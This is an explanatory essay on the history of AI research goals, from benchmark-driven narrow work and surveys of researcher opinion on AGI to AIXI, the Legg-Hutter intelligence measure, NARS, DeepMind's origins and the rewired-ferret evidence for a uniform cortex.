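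Wagstaff's complaint was that machine learning had become useless, not that it had become too narrow. Her proposed challenges for the field included saving $100 million through better decisions and saving a human life through a diagnosis. She held up as a model a system that detects when an unborn baby is short of oxygen, which is a very narrow task. Her count is good evidence that researchers were chasing scores, but it provides little evidence about whether they should have been pursuing general intelligence instead.

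A larger study looked at what researchers said they valued. Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes how she and her colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, the other leading machine learning conference, taken from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one expressed. Two people labelled 40% of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2021 preprint, performance was the most common value, expressed in 87% of the papers. In the final version, published in 2022, the team reported that 15% of the papers linked their project to a need in society and 1% discussed possible harm.

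Generalisation also came near the top of the list, but this is weaker evidence of interest in general intelligence than the word suggests. In machine learning, the term usually means doing as well on new examples as on the training examples, when both are of the same kind. A program that recognises cats in new photographs generalises in this sense, even if it can do nothing else. The list also comes from highly cited papers, which show what the field admired rather than what its average member worked on.

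In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and two colleagues measured how widely AI papers on the arXiv preprint server were spread across topics. The spread grew at first, as researchers tried deep learning on many kinds of problem, then stagnated and perhaps began to shrink. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities, concentrating on language, vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that worked closely with companies also covered a comparatively narrow range, which left smaller institutions to preserve some of the variety.

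This narrowing of research topics is different from working on narrow tasks. If a single learning procedure suffices for everything, researchers should converge on it, and topics that depend on other methods should shrink. But researchers would also converge if they were following fashion, or if companies had bought hardware that suited one method. Counting topics cannot distinguish between these explanations.

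More recent work has tried to automate the reading of papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach of Birhane and her colleagues from 100 papers to abstracts across computer science, and tracks these values over time. It does not yet examine whether particular values are associated with more citations or funding, so it cannot show which values the field rewards. None of these studies counted how many people were working towards general intelligence.

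### Calls to return to human-level AI

Some of the field's senior figures thought the number was far too small. The most persistent was Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who helped prove the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem about search. His 1995 essay *Eye on the Prize* described how AI had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" that were good at one speciality, and predicted that it would soon move back. Ten years later it had not, and Nilsson returned to the subject in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, written for the 25th anniversary of AAAI.

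Nilsson proposed an "employment test". Human-level AI would be able to do the jobs that people do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. A separate special-purpose system for each job could pass the test, but there are thousands of jobs, so Nilsson argued for building one educable system that could learn any of them. It would start with a limited but still extensive set of built-in abilities, and people would teach it the rest. This is a kernel in the sense of a learning procedure, with far more built in than the blank learners that some others have hoped for.

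Ronald Brachman, then president of AAAI, made a different case in his 2005 presidential address, later published as *(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts*. AI had split into subfields such as vision, language, planning and learning, and Brachman did not believe that progress in each would add up to an intelligent system. He argued that combining the parts was a research problem in its own right, and that hardly anyone was working on it. He wanted an architecture that would integrate them, whereas Nilsson wanted a system that could learn. Brachman's goal is compatible with the view that intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities, so he could call for human-level AI without calling for a search for its core.

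While heading an office at DARPA, Brachman backed a large programme on cognitive assistants. It included CALO, a project to combine learning and reasoning in a single desktop assistant. CALO's best-known offshoot was Siri, which Apple bought in 2010 and put on its phones. People mostly used it to set timers and look things up.

In July 2006, researchers returned to Dartmouth College to mark 50 years since the summer project. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Minsky said the field needed a few bright people pursuing their own ideas instead of their supervisors'. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of intelligence, echoing the 1955 proposal. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen.

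Those votes help explain why the calls had so little effect. Even among people who cared enough about AI to attend its anniversary event, four-fifths expected no success within their working lives. A few enthusiasts set up separate conferences on AGI, while mainstream researchers kept working on benchmarks. Human-level AI did keep a place on the official agenda. In 2008 and 2009, AAAI ran a panel on the long-term effects of AI, whose brief included the prospect of machines reaching "human-level" abilities. But the panel was meant to consider how such machines would affect society, not how to build them.

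### The case for narrow tasks

General claims had failed again and again, which gave people who preferred narrow work a strong argument. The General Problem Solver and Cyc had both fallen well short of their aims. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build reasoning computers, ended in the early 1990s without the intelligent machines it had promised. Each failure took years to recognize because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, whereas a speech recognition team finds out within months whether its work has failed.

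Quick feedback also lets small gains accumulate. If a field reduces its error rate by a tenth every year, the change in any one year is small, but after 20 years an error rate of 50% will have fallen to 6%. Speech recognition improved in roughly this way for decades. Even Wagstaff, a critic of benchmark culture, counted spam filtering and machine translation in 2012 among the problems that machine learning had "effectively solved". That was generous to the translation programs of the time, but they had millions of users, which the General Problem Solver never did.

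Researchers may get better at the test without getting better at what it was meant to measure. AAAI's report cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target, and warns that test questions can end up in training data. In its survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding research back.

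Another weakness of contests is that they can only rank the ideas people enter. During the 1990s and 2000s, other methods often beat neural networks, and most researchers sensibly switched to them. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team, and a few others kept working on neural networks because they believed intelligence worked this way. If everyone had followed the rankings, there might have been no deep network to enter in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Without ImageNet, though, other researchers might have continued to ignore Hinton.

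Later developments therefore partly support both camps, though neither predicted them. Researchers arrived at general systems by taking methods that had succeeded on narrow tests and applying them to far more training data, not by integrating the subfields, as Brachman had hoped, or by automating one task after another. The result is closer to Nilsson's educable system, except that its builders supplied very little by hand and it learned most of its abilities from text.

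### AGI becomes a stated goal again

By the 2020s the most powerful organisations in the field were openly aiming at general intelligence. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) describes building AGI as the stated goal of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Nilsson would have recognised. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which treats AGI as largely a marketing idea, cites a second definition, from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI is reached when AI can generate $100 billion in profits.

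Such differences are one reason some researchers want the field to drop the goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) names six "traps" that make it hard for a research community to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. One is an illusion of consensus, where people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is the "goal lottery", where researchers adopt a goal for reasons that have little to do with its merits, such as money or excitement. A third is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers put off deciding what a system is for because they expect a general system to do whatever anyone wants.

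The paper recommends replacing AGI with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the community still needs a single unifying aim, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings", though this is at least as vague as AGI and people would disagree just as much about what it means.

The value of the advice depends partly on whether a kernel exists. If one learning procedure can produce competence in everything, improving it may also be the quickest way to reach specific goals, such as better diagnoses in hospitals. If general ability is only a collection of separate skills, it makes more sense to start with the skills people need than to aim at generality. The paper's concern about who chooses the goals applies in either case.

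The best-known evidence on what researchers think comes from the survey that accompanied AAAI's report. The society invited its community to answer questions on the report's 17 topics, and 475 people did. Two-thirds were mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the survey's results on AGI. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

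The percentages may not represent all 475 respondents, since people chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on AI with a physical body, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. People with strong feelings about AGI may have been more likely to choose the questions about it. The respondents also answered before the models of 2026 existed. Those models are much more capable, but their makers used new training methods as well as greater size. It is therefore hard to say whether the respondents would have called this scaling up current approaches.

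The question behind the 77% made people choose between two priorities. Someone who wants AGI could still put an acceptable level of risk first, so the result doesn't show that most researchers oppose AGI. Other answers suggest that many of them want research on general abilities to continue. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 47% called it essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning and another 42% called it valuable. In the same group, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic, as the early programs were. These people have not given up on human-level AI, but they doubt that the companies' method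 is enough to reach it.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the survey did not define AGI and the analysis covered fewer than one in twenty of those invited. Still, the result differs greatly from that at the Dartmouth anniversary, where two-fifths had said "never".

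Doubts about scaling have continued into late 2026. AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every few years, published its third report in November. The report calls the last five years the "scaling era", according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), and finds that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin's summary in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). It is not quite independent confirmation of the AAAI survey, because Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who chaired the AI100 panel, was also on the AAAI panel.

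Measured by money, computing power and influence over what other researchers work on, the pursuit of AGI is now mainstream for the first time since the 1960s. Most academic researchers would probably not put it first, and some prominent ones, such as Yann LeCun, reject the term itself. But universities no longer build the leading models. AAAI's report attributes this to the models' scale and cost, and says that more and more researchers are moving to companies, where the hardware is. Most respondents to the London survey thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, which implies that it sets many of them.

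However, the companies still measure progress largely by the common task method, as researchers did when the field focused on narrow tasks. They use separate benchmarks for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and publish the scores side by side whenever they release a new model.

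## AIXI and NARS: the search outside the mainstream

While most AI researchers competed on benchmarks, a few kept asking whether general intelligence follows from a small set of principles. Two of their answers are unusually precise and nearly opposite. AIXI, which the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an agent that makes the best possible use of unlimited computing power. NARS, which Pei Wang has been developing for more than thirty years, is a working program built on the assumption that knowledge, time and memory will always run short.

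### Solomonoff induction

AIXI rests on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth summer project, published in 1964. One difficulty in prediction is that past observations fit many different rules. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that intelligence tests reward people for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

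Solomonoff made "simplest" exact by treating every explanation as a computer program. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them all. A long string of coin flips almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Every program also needs a weight. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) describes the weights by imagining a universal computer, which can run any program, being fed coin flips. A program's weight is the chance that the flips spell it out. For a program of n bits, that chance is 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. To make a prediction, one discards every program whose output contradicts the observations and adds up the weights of the rest.

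Suppose the digits so far are 0101010 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints these seven digits followed by endless zeros. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 1 with 99.9% probability. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the longer one determines all further predictions.

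If some program generates the sequence, this procedure makes no more than a fixed number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence goes on. That limit depends on the length of the shortest such program.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory, which is about a passive observer, to agents that act. He then worked with a doctoral student, Shane Legg, on a way to measure the intelligence of any such agent. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Legg and Hutter limited the total reward available in each environment to 1.

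They wrote the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, which builds Occam's razor into the score.

If there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5, the simple one would have a weight of 2^(−2), or 0.25, and the complex one a weight of 2^(−5), or about 0.031.

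| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.156 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.131 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, despite a much worse average, because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one.

The full measure has infinitely many environments, so nobody can add it up, but we can sometimes work out which of two agents must score higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. A program that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In their example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives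 a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting, so an agent that considers only its next reward will never climb on purpose.

Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. This is a strange result for a measure of general intelligence, and it arises because the measure averages performance over every world a computer could simulate, while people only have to cope with one.

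### How AIXI chooses, and why nobody can run it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took, and weights each by 2^(−length). For each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect up to some future date, assuming it also chooses as well as possible at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest total. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) states the whole rule in one line.

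For example, suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Under both programs, the left button always gives 1 point. The right button gives nothing if the shorter program is correct and 3 points if the longer one is. With one step remaining, AIXI presses left, because right would bring only 0.6 points on average. With ten steps remaining, pressing left every time would bring 10 points. Trying right first would bring 30 points if the longer program is correct, since AIXI can then keep pressing right, and 9 if it is not, since AIXI can then switch to left. The average is 13.2, so AIXI tries right first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. It explores only as long as it expects to gain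 more points from the information than it loses by exploring.

No computer can carry out this rule exactly. Weighing the programs requires determining which of them will eventually produce the right output, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. More computing time only improves the approximation.

Even without this problem, the planning would be infeasible. In a simplified version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used, the player has four moves and each observation is 16 bits long. That allows up to 262,144 combinations of move and observation per step, and about 5 × 10^21 over four steps. The same combinatorial explosion limited the General Problem Solver to puzzles.

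Hutter's remedy, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. A computer could run it in principle, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Veness and colleagues simplified AIXI further in MC-AIXI, an agent that replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It samples possible futures at random rather than examining them all, and spends more effort on the promising ones.

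MC-AIXI came close to the best possible performance on eight small problems without being told the rules. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for finding the gold, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the correct location only 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, while one that has heard two matching reports gains about 6.7, so it has to learn to listen more than once. MC-AIXI needed about 25,000 steps of experience to do well at this problem, 500,000 to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent who moved at random, and five million for a poker game with three cards.

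Pac-Man was the hardest test. The agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

MC-AIXI did at least as well as two other general-purpose learners wherever Veness and colleagues compared them. This is only weak evidence that a program derived from AIXI can learn unfamiliar tasks, because the team chose separate settings for each problem, including the length of the agent's memory, how far ahead it planned and how often it tried random actions. The problems were also about as far from everyday life as the Tower of Hanoi, and the team doubted that the agent could handle real images or sound.

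### Two theorems about simple theories

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no method a computer can run is both nearly as simple and nearly as general as Solomonoff's, if "general" means able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

The proof pairs any predictor that a computer can run with a second program. This program repeatedly works out the predictor's next guess and prints the opposite digit, so the predictor gets every digit of the sequence wrong. The second program is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. To learn all sequences with a complexity up to n, a predictor must therefore have a complexity of about n too, even with unlimited time and data.

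Legg added a second limit, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Predictors that can learn all sequences up to complexity n exist for every n, but beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a particular program is one of them. Legg put that point at around 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors would at some stage have to become mainly experimental.

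The best reply is that the sequences in the proof are very peculiar, because Legg showed that they take an enormous time to compute. If a program can print the nth digit of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps, one simple predictor will eventually learn that sequence. The world may contain few patterns that take longer to compute. But this predictor is far too slow to use, since it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each.

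A simple predictor can also learn sequences much more complex than itself. For instance, it can learn any repeating string, however long and irregular the repeated part is. So the theorem rules out a short program that learns everything, but not a short program that learns everything people care about. As with the "no free lunch" theorems, whether a kernel exists depends partly on what the world is like.

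The other objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer. A task that takes five lines in one programming language may take fifty in another. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, which adds only a constant to the number of mistakes. Legg and Hutter relied on this in 2007 when they presented their measure as unbiased.

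*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal computer that gives heavy weight to the hypothesis that the agent will never receive reward again if it departs from a certain rule of behaviour. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it brings at least a little reward, so it never discovers that the hypothesis is false. If the rule leads to correct predictions a third of the time, AIXI will keep following it, although guessing at random would be right half the time.

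The same trick can reverse rankings on the intelligence measure. Suppose a different computer swapped the two K values in the table above, making the complex environment the simpler one to describe. Agent B would then beat agent A by 0.263 to 0.069. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, proved that any behaviour a computer can produce, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of universal computer, and that AIXI scores close to the minimum under another. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no worthwhile proof of its superiority holds independently of the choice of computer.

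Nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude such contrived computers. One attempt to define a natural universal computer mathematically failed because the quantity it needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only computers that need few extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. But someone still has to choose the ordinary computer, and a computer rigged to make AIXI obey an arbitrary rule until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum needs only about ten extra bits to imitate it.

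Another response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's students, designed an agent that does this and eventually performs well on average, whichever computer defines the weights. But to explore enough, it must sometimes do things it has good reason to think are disastrous, which makes it a poor definition of intelligence in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

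In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey for that year's AGI conference, Bennett (2025) draws the more radical conclusion that it makes no sense to call a program intelligent on its own if changing the machine can turn the best program into the worst. A program's success also depends on the machine or body that runs it and the world in which the results count. On this view, a kernel made purely of software could not exist, though one that included a body and its surroundings might.

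### NARS and the shortage of everything

Wang objects to AIXI's starting point because he defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, a system has limited memory and processing power, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and some will concern things it knows nothing about. For Wang, these conditions are the reason minds need intelligence, whereas an agent like AIXI, which can examine every possible program, has no use for attention, forgetting or educated guesses.

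Legg and Hutter, by contrast, saw no reason to put limits on computing into the definition of intelligence, because those limits may change. They argued that if a breakthrough allowed machines to solve harder problems, those machines would surely be more intelligent. They compared intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define in the strongest possible way even though no practical test can confirm that a sequence is random.

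Under the Legg-Hutter measure, a machine that plays chess perfectly by checking every possible game would count as more intelligent, at least in chess, than one that plays quite well after looking at fifty positions. Wang's definition would reverse that ranking, because the second machine plays well with far less computation. For anyone looking for a core of general intelligence, Wang's definition has the advantage that a system meeting it can actually exist.

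NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) has no axioms (statements accepted without question), because any belief about the world may turn out to be wrong. It gives each belief two numbers, a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is f = w⁺/w, where w is the amount of evidence that bears on the belief and w⁺ is the amount in its favour. The confidence is c = w/(w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1.

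If the system has seen four ravens, three of them black, its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 3/4, or 0.75. With k = 1, its confidence is 4/5, or 0.8. After 400 ravens, 300 of them black, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is 0.998, and it gets closer to 1 with more ravens without ever reaching it.

Confidence shows how far new evidence could shift the frequency. If a fifth raven is black, the frequency rises to 4/5, and if it isn't, it falls to 3/5. The gap, 0.2, is exactly 1 minus the confidence. The constant k sets how much future evidence is included in this calculation. A single probability of 75% would not show whether it came from four ravens or four hundred, and a system needs that information when it has to decide quickly what to check.

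Every rule of inference in NARS calculates a frequency and a confidence for its conclusion. If robins are birds and birds are animals, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the system concludes that robins are animals with frequency 1 and confidence 0.81. Confidence falls further when the system generalises from a single example. If it has confidence 0.9 that a particular bird is a raven and the same confidence that the bird is black, it concludes that ravens are black with a confidence of only about 0.45. When two beliefs about the same thing rest on separate evidence, NARS adds the evidence together, so three black ravens out of four and one out of two become four out of six.

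The system applies the same rules to every subject. It never has time to apply them to everything, so it gives each task and concept a priority, works mostly on those with the highest priorities, and forgets some of the rest. Wang hopes this one process can account for reasoning, learning and planning, which other designs assign to separate modules. He describes a four-stage plan in which each stage adds a more expressive language and more rules of inference to the logic, and changes memory and control to match. Wang is searching for a kernel in the sense of a short learning procedure, and one that an ordinary computer can run.

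NARS has produced modest results. Researchers have used versions of it to play simple video games and to spot hazards in traffic-camera footage, but it has never come close to handling the range of tasks that a large language model can. Wang set out to reproduce a principle rather than particular abilities, so supporters can say that such comparisons are irrelevant, but this aim also makes it hard to tell whether the programme is succeeding. If the principle is right, a system that follows it should eventually learn unfamiliar subjects well, and after more than thirty years NARS has not clearly done so. However, Wang's team has always been tiny, and nobody has tried the design with anything close to the money and computing power that companies have put into neural networks.

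### The AGI community

The community that formed around the 2006 workshop welcomed work on AIXI and NARS. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had begun collecting papers in 2001 for a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out the same year as the workshop. Legg, who had worked for one of Goertzel's companies before going to study with Hutter, suggested the title.

According to Wang, many of these researchers regarded AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on specific problems. They could not agree on a definition or a method, but they agreed that intelligence was worth studying as a whole. Besides their conference and journal, they set up a society.

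In a 2014 survey for the journal, Goertzel tried to state what the members had in common, which he called the "core AGI hypothesis". It holds that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is fundamentally different from building systems with much narrower scope and weaker generalisation. Despite its name, this is not a claim that intelligence has a core. Someone who thinks a mind needs fifty different mechanisms can accept it, provided they think that making the mechanisms work together is a different kind of problem from building any one of them.

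Large language models have made the hypothesis harder to defend, because they grew out of methods for narrow tasks such as translation. But the biggest gains came after researchers stopped training a separate model for each task and trained one model on all kinds of text. This could count as the change from narrow to general that Goertzel had in mind.

Wang sorts the community's strategies into three groups. In the hybrid strategy, which Brachman recommended in 2005, researchers develop separate functions first and connect them afterwards, but parts built on different theories may not fit together. In the integrated strategy, they design an overall architecture first and then build modules to suit it, which requires them to know in advance how to divide up a mind. In the unified strategy, which Wang follows, they start with a single technique and extend it step by step. This is the only one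 of the three that depends on finding a core, and the risk is that no single technique is versatile enough.

Wang's guide lists 13 representative projects, which he chose because they aim at AGI, are still active and have published technical details. In his rough classification, six are integrated, seven are unified and none is hybrid. The unified group includes AIXI and NARS, as well as Cyc, which expresses all its knowledge in one formal language, and ChatGPT, which represents large language models in general. It also includes AERA, whose designers write only a small "seed" of code and expect the system to build the rest from experience.

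These categories are not exact. Bennett describes NARS as a hybrid because it combines symbolic rules with degrees of evidence, but Wang treats the two as parts of a single logic. In Bennett's survey, Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, combines logic, neural networks and a large store of linked knowledge. It is the community's best-known project, and it is not a search for one small principle. Voss took an intermediate position in 2002, expecting general intelligence to consist of a limited number of closely connected components. He thought computers were already good enough for a practical system, which now looks very optimistic.

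The history of Soar, an architecture Newell helped create, is a more direct test of whether one mechanism is enough. Its builders tried for many years to use as few mechanisms as possible. Up to the eighth version, Soar had one way to represent permanent knowledge and one way to learn, called chunking, which stores the result of solving a problem as a new rule. The team later added three more kinds of learning, one from rewards, one from remembered events and one for general facts, because a single mechanism could not easily capture all the knowledge available to the system. This doesn't prove that a single learning mechanism cannot work, since chunking may have been the wrong one.

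The community has stayed small. In most years its conference proceedings contain a few dozen papers, while the largest machine learning conferences attract well over ten thousand people. It has not produced a system that rivals the leading commercial models, and its name, AGI, is now attached to those models. Wang complains that many people now equate AGI with large language models and have never heard of the alternatives.

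Researchers are still working on AIXI, trying to fill gaps left by *Universal Intelligence* and the papers that followed it. One gap is that AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI itself, so it cannot model a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to settings with several agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a much wider range of goals. It also examines why AIXI's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1, which occurs because some programs stop producing output. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. *A Model-Free Universal AI* followed in February 2026.

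Lakatos criticised Carnap's followers for solving problems that their own programme had created, and some of this work is open to the same criticism. For example, the idea that missing probability is a form of death arose only from AIXI's mathematics. But any real intelligent system has to reason about a world that contains itself and other agents like it, so progress on that problem would matter even to people who have no interest in AIXI.

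### From the theory to DeepMind

The theory has had its greatest influence through the people who worked on it. After finishing his doctorate with Hutter in 2008, Legg went to University College London to study neuroscience and met Demis Hassabis there. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Its declared aim was to build general intelligence, a subject most of the field avoided at the time. Google bought the company in 2014. Joel Veness and David Silver, two of the researchers behind MC-AIXI, also joined DeepMind, and Hutter joined later.

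DeepMind pursued the same question with a different method. Its first famous system learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. Legg, Veness and Silver all worked on it. Testing one agent on many games is a small, practical version of the Legg-Hutter measure, and unlike MC-AIXI, the system used the same settings for every game. But its learning came from a deep neural network that was not derived from Solomonoff's theory. This fits Legg's 2006 conclusion that very general learners would have to come from experiment.

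The theory also led to a prediction that has held up well. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text. Compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, since a program that can predict the next letter needs fewer bits to store it. Hutter thought a program could compress an encyclopedia extremely well only if it had a good model of both English and the world. Legg and Hutter went further, arguing that a program good enough at compressing conversations could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in a written conversation. Few people at the time expected so much from predicting text. Legg and Hutter also reported the objection that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general AI.

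Large language models acquired a great deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict text. This is the closest the AIXI programme has come to passing the hardest of the three tests for a live search, which requires new results that the central idea predicted. The programme does not fully pass, because the people who built the models mostly had other reasons for training them this way.

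Legg and Hutter co-wrote a Google DeepMind report (Genewein and colleagues) arguing that training a very large model to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's universal predictor, and that adding planning follows AIXI's design. If so, there may be no basic theoretical barrier to taking current methods well beyond human level. The report calls these arguments incomplete and accepts that AIXI's theory is not the main force behind modern AI. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which was not enough by itself to show engineers how to build a modern engine.

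## One learning algorithm: from the cortex to large language models

Many people who expected intelligence to come from a short learning procedure got the idea from the brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that covers the human brain, takes part in seeing, hearing, speaking and planning, yet one patch of it looks much like another under a microscope. Most of it has six layers, and the same main types of cell appear throughout. In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that the patches look alike because they all work in the same way. According to this *uniform-cortex hypothesis*, the visual cortex processes vision only because it receives signals from the eyes, and it would process sound if it received signals from the ears instead. If so, evolution needed to find only one learning procedure and copy it across the cortex, and engineers might need to find only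 that one too.

The cortex is not perfectly uniform. Anatomists have divided it into dozens of areas by the size, density and arrangement of the cells. The layer that receives most of the incoming sensory signals, for example, is thick in the visual cortex but hard to make out in the area that controls movement. Mountcastle's supporters regard these differences as adjustments to a common circuit, a view that is hard to disprove by looking at tissue. A better test is to send a patch of cortex signals it doesn't normally receive and see how it develops.

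### The rewired ferrets

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets, whose nerve connections are still growing at birth. The researchers removed the inputs that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual signals. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, published in 1990, the team reported that this cortex had formed an orderly map of what the animal saw. The same piece of cortex could apparently represent either sound, which the ear sorts along a single line by pitch, or the two-dimensional image from the retina.

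Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether the rewired auditory cortex also develops the visual cortex's map of edge angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds to edges at a particular angle. This angle changes gradually across the surface, except at points called pinwheels, where all the angles meet. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and recorded which parts of the auditory cortex became active. They found the same kind of map, including pinwheels, and individual neurons were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex.

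The map was less orderly than the one in the visual cortex of normal ferrets, though. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. The long-range connections between neurons had shifted only partway towards the visual pattern. Sharma and colleagues concluded that incoming signals shape the cortex "within limits". If the auditory cortex were a blank general-purpose learner, its map should have matched the normal visual map more closely. Some of the order may not have come from the eyes, because the auditory thalamus has its own chemical gradients that help guide the arriving fibres.

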